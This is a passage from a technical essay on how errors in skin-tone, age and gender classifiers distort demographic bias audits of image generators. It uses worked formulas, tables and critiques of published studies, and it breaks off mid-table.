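Maurya and colleagues suggest measuring reliability on synthetic images. A direct test would take little work, since ten people from different regions could label a few hundred of the portraits. The important question would be whether GPT-5 mini's labels differ from the human median by the same amount for high-income and low-income portraits.

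### INFELM's classifier

Jin and colleagues, who work at TikTok, did test their labeller on synthetic faces. They designed it to overcome the weaknesses of matching pixels to swatches. It combines two sources of information:

1. A small network looks at the shape of the face. The researchers trained it on faces that they had generated for six groups by geographic origin, such as European and South Asian, in dim, natural and bright light.
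2. A second program extracts the 15 dominant skin colours and how much of the face each one covers, which preserves more detail than one average.

A final network merges the two and returns a tone. The table compares its precision, the share of its labels that are correct, with that of two other methods. HEIM, an earlier benchmark, averages the skin pixels and picks the nearest swatch. The other method matches the picture to written descriptions of the tones, as CLIP does.

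| Test images | What counts as correct | HEIM | Caption matching | INFELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 292 images in three classes | Exact class | 70.8% | 52.2% | 86.9% |
| 2,337 synthetic faces on the Monk scale | Within one tone | 35.9% | 30.5% | 90.3% |

INFELM's gains are 16 and 54 percentage points. The larger gain probably overstates what the design contributes, because INFELM was trained on 9,345 other faces from the same synthetic collection, with the same kind of human labels, and the two alternatives were not. Some of its advantage will come from fitting how those annotators use the scale. Jin and colleagues report no test on a collection that INFELM was not trained on, and they removed images with poor-quality faces beforehand.

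Using face shape also lets race affect the skin-tone label again, because INFELM learns which features go with which origin group and can adjust the tone accordingly. This may be one reason its labels match human labels so well, since Cook and colleagues' raters also judged Black people's skin to be darker than the colour meter measured. An auditor measuring how dark the skin is in the picture would want to remove that adjustment, but one predicting what viewers will report might keep it.

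The study is also somewhat circular, because RealisticVision 5.1, which generated the training faces, is one of the nine generators it audits. Jin and colleagues could have checked whether this affected the results by retraining on faces from a generator outside the audit.

### Where light ends and dark begins

INFELM's 90.3% accuracy figure counts a label one tone away as correct. Maurya and colleagues' three-band test also overlooks some one-tone errors. It classes tones 5 and 6 as "fair", so it doesn't count confusing them as an error. But their audit separates light from dark between those two tones, so the test doesn't measure the accuracy of the light/dark labels on which the published percentages depend.

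Small disagreements between labellers can change a reported result. GPT-5 mini gave GPT-5 Image mini's portraits for the less restrictive low-income prompts a mean tone of 5.32 and labelled 54.6% of them light. If a second labeller agreed on nine portraits in ten and labelled the rest tone 6 instead of tone 5, the mean would rise only to 5.42, but the light share would fall to 44.6%, and the headline would change from "mostly light" to "mostly dark". A disagreement of this size is quite likely, since trained annotators often differ by one tone.

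The second labeller would also widen the gap between the income groups. The matching high-income portraits had a mean tone of 3.63 and were 97.1% light, so few of them can have been close to the cutoff for light. If none of them changed label, the gap would grow from 42.5 to 52.5 percentage points, even though the labeller had the same tendency for both groups.

The cutoff for light skin can matter even more than the labeller. Tang and colleagues count only tones 1 to 3 as light. Under Maurya and colleagues' definition, 91.4% of Grok's high-income portraits were light, but the median tone was 4, so at most half would be light under Tang and colleagues' cutoff. Maurya and colleagues also publish each group's mean, median and full ten-tone distribution, which don't depend on a cutoff.

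## Error rates of age labels

Age, like skin tone, varies continuously, and auditors choose where to divide it into groups. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* divides it at 10, 20, 40 and 60. A program that takes a person who looks 27 for 34 still assigns the right group, but if it takes someone who looks 39 for 40, the label changes from 20–39 to 40–59. Most wrong age labels therefore fall on faces near a cutoff. Human raters also have trouble with these faces, which helps explain why they agree less about age than about gender or race.

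### Bands and years

FairFace chooses one of nine age bands. DeepFace, InsightFace and MiVOLO estimate an age in years, and researchers usually score such estimates by their mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ_i |e_i − a_i|

Here e_i is the estimated age of face i, a_i is its correct age, and n is the number of faces. An MAE of 3 means the estimates are too high or too low by three years on average.

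The MAE gives a rough idea of how many labels will be wrong once an auditor sorts the estimates into bands. If ages are spread evenly within a band and no error is larger than the band, then:

share of the band's faces labelled outside it = MAE / width of the band

A three-year overestimate moves a face out of a 20-year band only if the face is in the top three years of that band, as 3 in 20 faces are. A program with an MAE of 3 years would mislabel about 15% of the faces in a 20-year band and 30% of those in a ten-year band. It would mislabel fewer in a band at the end of the scale, such as 60 and over, because that band borders only one other.

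The MAE doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose one program labels everyone three years too old, and another labels half of the people three years too old and the other half three years too young. Both have an MAE of 3. But the first can only lower an audit's count of people under 40, because it never labels anyone too young, while the second moves some people into that group and others out of it.

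An auditor can split age estimates given in years at any age, but can only merge FairFace's age bands. The result can depend on whether the auditor merges the bands before or after choosing a label. Suppose FairFace gives a face 30% for 20–29, 30% for 30–39 and 35% for 40–49 (invented numbers). If the auditor chooses the highest-scoring band first, the label is 40–49 and the face counts as middle-aged. If the auditor first adds the scores for the two younger bands, they total 60% and the face counts as young.

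### FairFace on real and generated faces

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested FairFace's age labels on three sets of photographs. FairFace labelled 86% of the faces correctly in FACES, which has no children or teenagers, and 73% across all three sets. If the 73% is a plain average of the three sets' scores, FairFace averaged about two-thirds on the other two, APPA-REAL and FG-NET. The children in those two sets don't explain the lower accuracy, because FairFace did best on children.

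These figures may understate how well FairFace labels apparent age, which is what an audit needs. FairFace learned from crowd workers' judgments of how old people look. If a test uses actual ages as the reference, FairFace is marked wrong when it gives a 42-year-old who looks 37 the label that most viewers would.

The study also tested FairFace's age labels on its 40,000 generated portraits. The prompts expressed age in words: "girl" or "boy" for 0–9, "teenager" for 10–19, "young" for 20–39, "middle-aged" for 40–59 and "old" for 60 and over. Nearly all of FairFace's errors put a person in a neighbouring age band, and it was comparatively accurate for people over 60.

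Teenagers and young adults were often indistinguishable in the pictures. Middle-aged people looked older in images from Kolors, SANA and FLUX and younger in those from Qwen and Wan2.1. The researchers therefore attribute most of the errors to the images, since a face can look older or younger than its prompt specified. This is plausible, but it rests on their own inspection of the pictures, as their volunteers judged race but not age.

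FairFace hardly ever confused young with middle-aged faces, so the researchers argue that its errors can't explain why prompts with negative emotions produce more middle-aged people. But as with gender, the test was probably easier than the audit, because prompts that name the age group produce few faces close to 40.

The study's main finding about age, that the images overrepresent people under 40, doesn't depend on such details. When the prompt named no emotion, people under 40 made up between 78.5% (FLUX) and 100% (SANA) of the faces, compared with 62.7% of the world population. FairFace sometimes labelled middle-aged people as old, so the true share of old people in the images is probably even smaller than the published one.

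### Errors in both directions may not cancel

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that the age errors tend to cancel out in the totals, but whether they do depends on how many people of each age the images show. Suppose a generator draws 80 young and 20 middle-aged people, and a program labels 10% of the young people middle-aged and 20% of the middle-aged people young. The program would then count 76 young and 24 middle-aged people. These error rates are invented, and higher than FairFace's for these two groups.

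| How the person looks | Labelled young | Labelled middle-aged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Middle-aged | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The audit would report 76% young people instead of 80%. The program mislabels middle-aged people at twice the rate of young people, but there are four times as many young people, so it mislabels more of them. The reported middle-aged share would be 24% instead of 20%, and a third of the people labelled middle-aged would look young.

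With 50 young and 50 middle-aged people, the same program would report 55% young, an error in the opposite direction. The errors would cancel only if two-thirds of the people were young. The test on generated portraits had equal numbers in all five age groups, but in the audit, six of the eight generators drew people aged 20–39 more than 80% of the time. Errors that cancelled in the test might therefore not cancel in the audit.

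This matters most at the cutoff of 20, where the images are ambiguous. The study reports that more than 60% of SANA's faces were White girls aged 10–19. If many of those faces could equally be 22, a different labeller might put most of them in the 20–39 band. The claim that SANA mainly generates teenagers would then no longer hold, but the finding that it generated nobody over 40 would still stand.

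When the study combines age with gender and race, it merges the three youngest bands into one "young" group, which removes the problem at age 20. But the merged group includes both five-year-olds and 38-year-olds, so it can't show that the generators rarely draw children.

### The AI-Face labels

*AI-Face* has age labels for far more generated faces than any audit described here. It contains 1,245,660 generated faces and 400,885 real ones. The generated faces come from deepfake videos, older face generators called GANs, and diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion. Its purpose was to test whether fake-face detectors work equally well for different groups of people.

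The researchers distrusted Face++ and InsightFace because these tools were trained on real faces, so they trained their own classifiers, one for gender and one for age. Each classifier passes a face through CLIP's image network, which was not retrained, and then through a small network that predicts the label. The training images came from IMDB-WIKI, a set of photographs from the film database IMDb and from Wikipedia, with ages taken from profile data. The researchers gave rare age groups extra weight in training.

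The five age bands in *AI-Face* were 0–14, 15–24, 25–44, 45–64 and 65 and over. The 25–44 band contained 49.67% of the faces. This share isn't directly comparable with those in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, because a 42-year-old is an "adult" in one study and "middle-aged" in the other. FairFace can't reproduce the *AI-Face* bands either, since it has no cutoff at 15, 25, 45 or 65.

To check the labels, three people labelled two sets of 1,000 images, and the majority label counted as correct:

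- One set came from two deepfake datasets with existing labels. The researchers chose images whose existing labels differed from their own, as these were likely to be hard cases. Against one of the older datasets, A-FF++, the new labels were more accurate by 48 percentage points for age and almost 79 points for gender.
- The other set was a random sample from two more deepfake datasets. Here the researchers checked only gender, because the older datasets had too few age classes.

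The check shows that the new labels are much better than the old ones where the two disagree, but it is weak evidence about the age labels in the dataset as a whole. Disputed images are harder than average, which makes the new labels look worse than they are. The old labels are also likely to be wrong on these images, which exaggerates the new labels' advantage. A random sample would have avoided both problems, but the random sample had no age check.

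The images in the check also came from datasets of manipulated video, while most of the generated faces in *AI-Face* came from diffusion models. A deepfake is usually made from footage of a real person, whose wrinkles and hairline may remain after editing. A diffusion model generates the whole face, so an auditor of text-to-image models learns little from this check about how often a labelling program gets age wrong on those models' images.

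The program's results look better on IMDB-WIKI, the photograph collection it was trained on. There it correctly labelled 93.9% of people aged 15–24, compared with 29.4% for Face++ and 6.9% for InsightFace. For children under 15, the two older tools were right about 2.2% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. Some of the gap must exist because only the new program had trained on this collection. But the results for children and teenagers are still a warning for auditors who use InsightFace for age, since it could make a generator appear to draw almost no one in those age groups.

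### Official tests on photographs of real people

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software that developers submit, mainly because new laws require shops and websites to check customers' ages. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran the programs on about 11 million photographs from four government collections. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE), in years, of five of the 33 programs in the August 2025 edition for people aged 18 to 24.

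| Program | Mugshots | Immigration office portraits | Border webcam photographs | Visa photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| innovatrics-001 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| regula-000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| yoti-003 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| inbut-000 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| hzailu-001 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 7.8 |

The lowest and highest errors in the edition, 1.9 and 10.5 years, both appear here. The 93.9% for *AI-Face* is hard to accept as a general accuracy because, by the formula above, an error rate of 6.1% in a ten-year band corresponds to an MAE of about 0.6 years, a third of the best result in the official test. If photographs of the same actors appeared in both the training and test sets, that could explain the score.

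NIST has continued to add programs, and it last refreshed the results on 29 July 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*). In the February 2026 update, the lowest MAE for South Asian women was 2.5 years (Biometric Update, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). By the May update, average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were falling among the newest programs (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). No program is best at everything, and rankings change with the ages tested, the demographic mix and the image resolution (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*).

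An auditor can't apply these error rates to generated images, partly because the 33 programs came from developers such as Yoti and Idemia and don't include FairFace or DeepFace. The error also depends heavily on the type of photograph. The program inbut-000 was off by 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 on visa photographs, although both show real people facing a camera. Most programs did worse on border webcam photographs than on office portraits, which Hanaoka and colleagues attribute to image quality because the demographics were the same. Generated faces differ from those in all four collections, often because they have smooth skin and make-up, and the test didn't measure the effect of cosmetics.

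NIST also scores estimates against people's real ages, not how old they look. In one experiment, its researchers ran six programs on a decade of daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina. Rijo reports that all six overestimated his age by around five years. The programs may share a bias, or Kalina may look older than he is, in which case the estimates would be correct for an audit of apparent age.

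The official tests are more useful for identifying things to check. Eyeglasses changed the estimates of several programs. In the first edition, errors were almost always higher for women than for men, and they varied with region of birth. Rijo gives the example of a program that estimated that 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe were 25 or older, compared with 84% of those born in West Africa.

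If FairFace overestimated the ages of Black people in this way, the error could distort any audit that combines age with race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that young Black women made up only 1.3% of the faces on average, against about 5.3% of the world population. The study counts everyone under 40 as young, so a 17-year-old mistaken for 25 would still be counted correctly. Only women who look close to 40 could be wrongly excluded, and they are unlikely to account for a shortfall of three-quarters.

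## How label errors change reported percentages

An error rate measures how often a program mislabels individual images, but audits report the percentage of images that show each group. A program that mislabels more than one woman in ten can produce a percentage of women that is too low, too high or exactly right, depending on the true percentage of women in the images.

### The formula for two groups

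Suppose a share p of the people in a set of images are women and the rest are men. The labeller is right about a share a of the women and a share b of the men. The people it labels "woman" are the women it gets right plus the men it gets wrong:

observed share of women = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Lyu and colleagues found that FairFace correctly identified 88.3% of the women and 98.7% of the men in generated images that people had also labelled. The table applies these rates to 100 images.

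| Women in the images | Women labelled "woman" | Men labelled "woman" | Reported share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.65 | 1.26 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 8.83 | 1.17 | 10.0% |
| 30 | 26.49 | 0.91 | 27.4% |
| 50 | 44.15 | 0.65 | 44.8% |
| 80 | 70.64 | 0.26 | 70.9% |

When women are rare, the reported share of women is too high. FairFace seldom mislabels a man, but there are so many men that about a third of the people it labels "woman" in the first row are men. The two errors cancel when women make up 10% of the people, and above that the reported share is too low because the women mislabelled as men outnumber the men mislabelled as women.

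The formula can also be written around that balancing point:

observed share − 10% = 0.87 × (p − 10%)

The factor 0.87 is a + b − 1. Each reported share is therefore 13% closer to 10% than the real share is, and the error grows as the real share gets further from 10%. Another labeller would have a different balancing point and factor. If it mislabelled men and women at the same rate, the balancing point would be 50%, and any unbalanced generator would look more balanced than it is.

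Lyu and colleagues cite a Bloomberg investigation in which women made up about 3% of the judges drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. If a labeller with FairFace's error rates had produced that 3%, the real share would have been about 2%, and the conclusion would be the same. But if a generator matched the profession exactly, with women as 34% of its judges, the same labeller would label only 30.9% as women. An auditor who didn't know the error rates would conclude that women were slightly underrepresented.

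### Equal accuracy, different results

Two labellers with the same average accuracy can distort the same audit in opposite directions. The three labellers in this table are invented, and each labels 90% of people correctly when there are equal numbers of men and women.

| Labeller | Women correct | Men correct | Reported when 30% are women | Reported when 50% are women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 34% | 50% |
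| B | 81% | 99% | 25% | 41% |
| C | 99% | 81% | 43% | 59% |

Teo and colleagues found the same thing with real classifiers. Two classifiers sorted generated faces by whether the hair was black, each with an average accuracy of about 88%. The larger group made up 64.3% of the faces. The first classifier placed 59.9% of the faces in that group and the second placed 56.6%, because the second was less accurate for the larger group and more accurate for the smaller one.

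They also drew photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, in fixed proportions, so the true shares were known. A classifier for "young" averaged 80.1% accuracy and one for "attractive" averaged 79.4%, but the "young" classifier misstated the shares by 17.6% on average, against 12.7% for the "attractive" one. The "young" classifier's accuracy differed by ten points between its two groups, while the "attractive" classifier's differed by less than three. Both attributes are matters of opinion, so the example illustrates only the arithmetic.

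Readers therefore need the accuracy for each group, not just a single overall figure, to work out how far off a published percentage is and in which direction.

### Several groups

With more than two groups, a mislabelled person can go to any of the others, and the formula needs the whole confusion matrix:

observed share of group i = Σ_j p_j × m(i | j)

Here p_j is the real share of group j, and m(i | j) is the share of group j that the labeller puts in group i. With seven race groups, m contains 42 kinds of error. The next table is an invented example in which the labeller does well on three groups and poorly on Latino faces.

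| How the person looks | Share of the images | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Asian | Labelled Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 95% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Black | 10% | 1% | 97% | 0% | 2% |
| Asian | 15% | 2% | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| Latino | 15% | 36% | 2% | 6% | 56% |
| Reported share | | 62.8% | 10.0% | 15.9% | 11.3% |

The labeller is right about 95% of White people, but it also labels more than a third of the Latino people as White, so the White share is almost three points too high. The Black share is correct only because the people wrongly labelled Black offset the Black people given other labels.

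Poor labels for one group also hide changes in the images. If the generator replaced all Latino people with White people, the true White share would rise by 15 points, but the audit would show a rise of about nine. The audit would still report 3.5% Latino people when there were none.

No group's reported share can be off by more than the total proportion of mislabelled images, because each mislabelled image moves one person from one group to another. This makes some findings very hard to attribute to label errors alone. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found that the race shares for the generator Proteus were at a total variation distance of 0.81 from the world population. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, and its maximum is 1. If Proteus had really matched the world population, FairFace would have had to mislabel at least 81% of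 the generator's faces. FairFace's worst result for White faces in that study's tests was 30% mislabelled, and even that rate across all faces would leave a distance of at least 0.51.

The ceiling is most useful when the labels are nearly always right. All the race and gender figures that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön report come from FairFace, which labelled gender correctly for 99.7% of their test faces and race for 95.7%. If those rates held for the rest of their images, no gender share would be off by more than about 0.3 percentage points and no race share by more than 4.3. The 4.3-point ceiling matters because one of the correction methods they tested brought every race group within about six points of an equal share. Label errors could account for much of the remaining imbalance, but not for the large imbalance before correction.

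### A test on 20,000 generated images

The formula assumes that the accuracies measured in a test also hold in the audit. In 2023, Teo and colleagues checked how far off real measurements were. They used GenData, their dataset of crowd-labelled images from Stable Diffusion and from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, two generators that produce faces without a prompt.

Four workers independently labelled each image or marked it "unidentifiable", and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. All four workers agreed on 97% of the images from the two face generators and 99% of those from Stable Diffusion. The researchers discarded the unidentifiable images, about 3% of the first group and 1% of the second, so GenData contains few of the difficult images that would turn up in an audit of occupations.

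They then ran four standard image classifiers over the faces in batches of 400 and compared the average reported share of women with the share in the human labels. Women made up 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces.

| Classifier | Women correct | Men correct | Reported share of women | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 5.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 5.5% |
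| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 7.2% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 17.1% |

The relative error is the difference between the reported and real shares, divided by the real share. Across both face generators and both attributes, gender and black hair, the classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 84% to 97%, and the relative errors ranged from 5% to 17%. VGG-16's labels gave a nearly even gender split where women were a clear majority.

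Teo and colleagues used CLIP to label gender in Stable Diffusion images, and it labelled 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men correctly. They used four prompts with nearly the same meaning.

| Prompt: "A photo with the face of..." | Real share of women | Reported share | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 9.1% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 6.6% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
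| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 1.5% |

CLIP was the most accurate labeller in the test, but its relative error for the prompt "an individual" was larger than ResNet-18's for StyleGAN2. More than four-fifths of the people in the "an individual" images were men, so mislabelling a few men as women noticeably increased the small percentage reported as women.

The relative error of 9.1% makes the difference look worse than it is. It is 1.7 percentage points divided by the women's share, and dividing the same 1.7 points by the men's share would give 2.1%. An "error of 9%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which share it is a percentage of. The prompt also mattered far more than the labeller did. Changing "one person" to "a person" raised the real share of women by 32 points.

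### Were earlier improvements smaller than the error?

Teo and colleagues compared the classifier errors they measured with the improvements claimed for methods of making face generators more balanced. A study of one method, importance weighting, reported a relative improvement of 2.35% for gender, and studies of two later methods reported further gains of 0.75% and 0.32%. All three figures are smaller than the 4.98% error of ResNet-18, their best gender classifier and the one the importance-weighting study used. Teo and colleagues concluded that the reported improvements may not be reliable.

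I think this comparison is too harsh in one respect. The 4.98% is an error in a single share, but an improvement is the difference between two shares. If the same classifier labels both sets of images with the same accuracy, its errors make a real difference look smaller but don't create one where none exists.

In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers trained a generator with and without importance weighting and labelled the generated images with ResNet-18. Weighting reduced the reported share of the larger gender group from 72.7% to 68.0%, an improvement of 4.7 points. After they adjusted for the classifier's errors, the share fell from 73.8% to 69.0%, an improvement of 4.8 points. For black hair, which ResNet-18 labelled less accurately, the reported improvement was 1.3 points and the adjusted one was 1.8, so label errors had reduced the reported improvement by more than a quarter.

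For the smallest claims, sampling error is a bigger problem than label error. The 0.32% gain corresponds to the larger group shrinking from 57.57% to 57.43% of the images. Even with perfect labels, a researcher would need nearly a million images from each generator to distinguish this 0.14-point change from chance at the usual 95% level.

### Comparisons under a constant error

Errors are constant if the labeller is equally accurate for women in every set of images being compared, and likewise for men. Only some comparisons remain valid under constant errors. The examples again use FairFace's rates of 88.3% and 98.7%.

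| Comparison | Real shares of women | Reported shares | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two occupations | 30% and 50% | 27.4% and 44.8% | A gap of 20 points becomes 17.4 |
| Ratio between two occupations | 3% and 6% | 3.9% and 6.5% | Twice as many becomes 1.7 times as many |
| One occupation against a workforce figure of 4.5% | 4% | 4.8% | A shortfall becomes a surplus |
| Distance of two occupations from 50% | 25% and 80% | 23% and 71% | 25 and 30 points become 27 and 21 |

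If a + b is more than 1, a higher real share of women gives a higher reported share, so the order of occupations or generators by that share stays the same. Differences between them keep their direction but shrink. The correlation between image shares and workforce shares across occupations doesn't change.

Label errors can change which occupations appear most biased, as the last row of the table shows. The occupation with 80% women is further from parity than the one with 25%, but the audit ranks them the other way round. FairFace mislabels women as men more often than the reverse, so it understates the bias of occupations drawn mainly as women. Auditors using it could wrongly conclude that the generator stereotypes doctors more than nurses.

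Comparing labelled percentages with census or workforce survey figures is also unreliable, because those figures didn't go through the same labeller. Comparisons with parity are affected too, so a generator whose images show exactly 50% women would appear to fall five points short.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* relies on the constant-error argument for its attractiveness ratings of the generated people. It compares each emotion with the same generator's neutral prompt and argues that the rating program's bias "cancels in the difference" unless that bias depends on the prompt. Error that adds the same amount to both ratings does cancel, but the measured difference is still smaller than the true one.

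### Errors that change with the prompt

Differential error, meaning label error whose rate varies with the prompt, the generator or the group shown, is more dangerous because it can produce a difference where there is none. Suppose a generator draws 30% women for each of two occupations. The labeller correctly labels 98.7% of the men in both, but 98% of the women in one occupation and 80% in the other, perhaps because people in the second wear helmets. The reported percentage of women would then be lower for the second occupation, even though the true percentages are equal.

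- First occupation: 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.013 = 30.3%
- Second occupation: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.013 = 24.9%

The audit reports a gap of more than five points that comes entirely from label errors. Such errors can also hide a real gap. If the second occupation had 37% women, the audit would report 30.4%, and the two occupations would look the same. Generating more images doesn't help, because both figures would converge on the wrong values.

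Accuracy can change much more between prompts. In Doh and colleagues' images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% of the "happy" women as women but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. If a generator drew equal numbers of men and women for both words, DeepFace would report about 35% women for "happy" and 6% for "unhappy". An auditor might publish this difference as a gender stereotype in the generator, although it came from labelling errors.

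Differences between generators can cause the same problem. For prompts without a trait, DeepFace correctly labelled 51.1% of the women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 76.5% of those from version 3.5, along with nearly all the men from both. If each version drew 50% women, they would appear to draw 26% and 38%. An audit that uses DeepFace to track whether newer versions are fairer, as Gupta and Brown's did, would report a 12-point improvement that came only from the newer version's faces being easier to label.

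A labeller's overall error rate can change with the prompt even if its error rate for each kind of person stays the same, because the prompt can change who appears in the images. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* used a program to rate attractiveness that, in a test on photographs, misrated 24% of middle-aged people and 8% of young ones. Middle-aged people made up 7.5% of the generated faces under the neutral prompt and 53.8% when the prompt asked for an angry person. The program therefore makes more mistakes on the angry faces, and the error doesn't cancel when the two prompts are compared. This effect is too small to explain the study's main result on attractiveness, since the share of faces rated low rose from 3.4% for neutral prompts to 46% for disgusted ones. A gender labeller that does worse on older women could cause the same problem in an audit of professions whose members the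 generator draws at different ages.

Reported percentages are most sensitive to changes in accuracy for the larger group. If 10% of the people in the images are women, a drop in accuracy for women from 88.3% to 60% lowers their reported share by 2.8 percentage points. A much smaller drop for men, from 98.7% to 95%, raises it by 3.3 points. In male-dominated jobs, the few men the software mislabels can therefore matter as much as the women it mislabels, although auditors tend to worry about the women.

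### Scores that are above zero for a fair generator

Many audits combine their results in one bias score, which sampling can inflate. The model bias score that Lyu and colleagues used averages the absolute difference between the shares of men and women over all prompts. It should be 0 for a perfectly fair generator, but with 20 images per prompt it would be about 0.18, even if every label were right. Such a generator would produce exactly ten men and ten women for only about 18% of prompts, and every other split adds a positive number to the average.

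Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved this for several scores of the kind and confirmed it for others by simulation. They studied how much a model's accuracy varies between groups of people, but the mathematics is the same for shares that vary between prompts. An average of absolute differences is always too high, by Jensen's inequality: the absolute value of an average can't be more than the average of the absolute values. For the variance of the shares, they give the exact size of the excess:

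expected variance = real variance + average sampling variance

With 20 images per prompt, a 50% share has a sampling variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 20, or 0.0125. A fair generator's shares would therefore vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An auditor can estimate this sampling variance and subtract it from the observed variance between prompts.

Label error affects the same scores differently. The next table gives the model bias score for a generator that draws the same share of women for every prompt. The score is given first for unlimited images with correct labels, then for 20 images per prompt with correct labels, and finally for 20 images per prompt with FairFace's error rates.

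| Women drawn | Unlimited images, correct labels | 20 images, correct labels | 20 images, FairFace's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

For a balanced generator, nearly all of the false bias comes from having few images. For a clearly one-sided generator, sampling hardly matters and most of the error comes from the labels. Label errors can raise the score, as in the second row, or lower it, as in the third. Generating more images removes the sampling error but not the label error, so with FairFace's errors the balanced generator's score would settle at about 0.10 instead of 0.

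Lyu and colleagues' finding that the generators are biased holds despite the sampling problem. On a scale where 1 means only men and −1 only women, nearly 90% of their prompts scored above 0.2 or below −0.2, whereas about 26% would be expected to with a fair generator and 20 images per prompt. The sampling problem does matter when comparing generators with close scores, and in that study the choice of labeller changed their order.

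Label errors can also distort bias scores more when there are more groups. In *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo and Cheung (2021) built sets of CelebA photographs with known shares of each group and labelled them with a classifier. They describe a "pinching effect", in which label errors give fair sets a score above 0 and completely one-sided sets a score below the maximum. They combined up to four attributes, such as gender, smiling and black hair, to make two, four, eight or 16 groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error rose from 0.018 for two groups to 0.176 for 16 with a score based on squared differences, but only to 0.116 with one based on absolute differences. Audits that cross gender with race and age cover combinations that simpler audits miss, but they have 16 or more groups, so their scores are probably among the least reliable.

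### Confidence intervals that leave out the labels

A confidence interval shows how much a result would vary if the auditor generated a new set of images, but it is usually calculated as if the labels were correct. Teo and colleagues calculated ordinary 95% intervals for the shares in GenData. ResNet-18's interval for women in the StyleGAN2 images ran from 60.2% to 61.8%, but the real share was 64.2%. None of the 16 intervals for the two face generators contained the real share, and only one of the four for Stable Diffusion did. The classifiers gave consistent results, but their errors shifted most of the intervals away from the real share.

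More images make this worse. If a generator draws 50% women and FairFace reports 44.8%, the interval narrows around 44.8%:

| Images | Margin of error | Chance that the interval contains 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.7 points | 82% |
| 350 | ±5.2 points | about 50% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 9% |

With 1,000 images, the auditor would usually announce a statistically significant shortage of women for a generator that had none.

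Many audits calculate intervals with the bootstrap, which draws images at random from the existing set, with repeats, and recalculates the result many times. Each image keeps its label, so a woman mislabelled as a man stays mislabelled in every round. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that nearly all of its bootstrap intervals are narrower than 0.03 and takes this as confirmation that 1,000 images per condition are enough. They are enough to deal with sampling error, but FairFace mislabelled race in about 10% of the photographs in the study's own test, so the uncertainty from the labels could be several times wider than the intervals.

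The bootstrap has a separate fault when the result is a bias score. The original images already contain some imbalance by chance, and resampling them adds more, which pushes the score up further. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups, with a model that was equally accurate for every group. None of the ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct value, which was no variation between groups. When the groups really differed, the ordinary intervals contained the correct value 10% to 15% of the time. Subtracting the sampling variance from both sources raised this to between 93% and nearly 100%. The fault is small with 1,000 images per condition and only four groups, but it would be serious for an audit with 20 images per prompt. Their method corrects only for sampling, so the interval would still leave out uncertainty from label errors.

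### A more accurate labeller can give a worse answer

The labeller with the highest accuracy, which auditors usually choose, can give a less accurate percentage than one that makes more errors. Suppose 30% of the people are women. One labeller is right about 80% of the women and all of the men, so it labels 94% of the images correctly but reports 24% women. Another is right about 70% of the women and 87% of the men. It labels only 82% of the images correctly but reports 30.1% women, because its errors nearly cancel. They would no longer cancel on a set with a different share of women, so the hope that errors will cancel is not a good reason to choose a labeller.

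Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger result for a related problem. They studied how to measure whether a program, such as one that approves loans, treats two groups of people differently when nobody has recorded each person's group and a second program guesses it. They showed that in some cases the real difference in treatment is zero, but even the most accurate possible guesser gives an estimate of one, the largest difference there can be.

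This happens if the guesser relies on the thing the auditor wants to measure. An image audit could have the same problem. Suppose an auditor asks whether a generator gives hard hats to men more often than to women, and the generator gives them to half of the men and half of the women. Hard hats were a good sign of a man in most of the pictures the labeller learned from, so using them makes it more accurate overall. But if it labels everyone in a hard hat "man" and everyone else "woman", the audit will report that all the men wear hard hats and none of the women do.

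Awasthi and colleagues also tested seven gender classifiers on census records to see how well each could measure whether an income-prediction program treats men and women differently. The true difference was 0.115.

| Guesser | Accuracy | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.46% | 0.124 |
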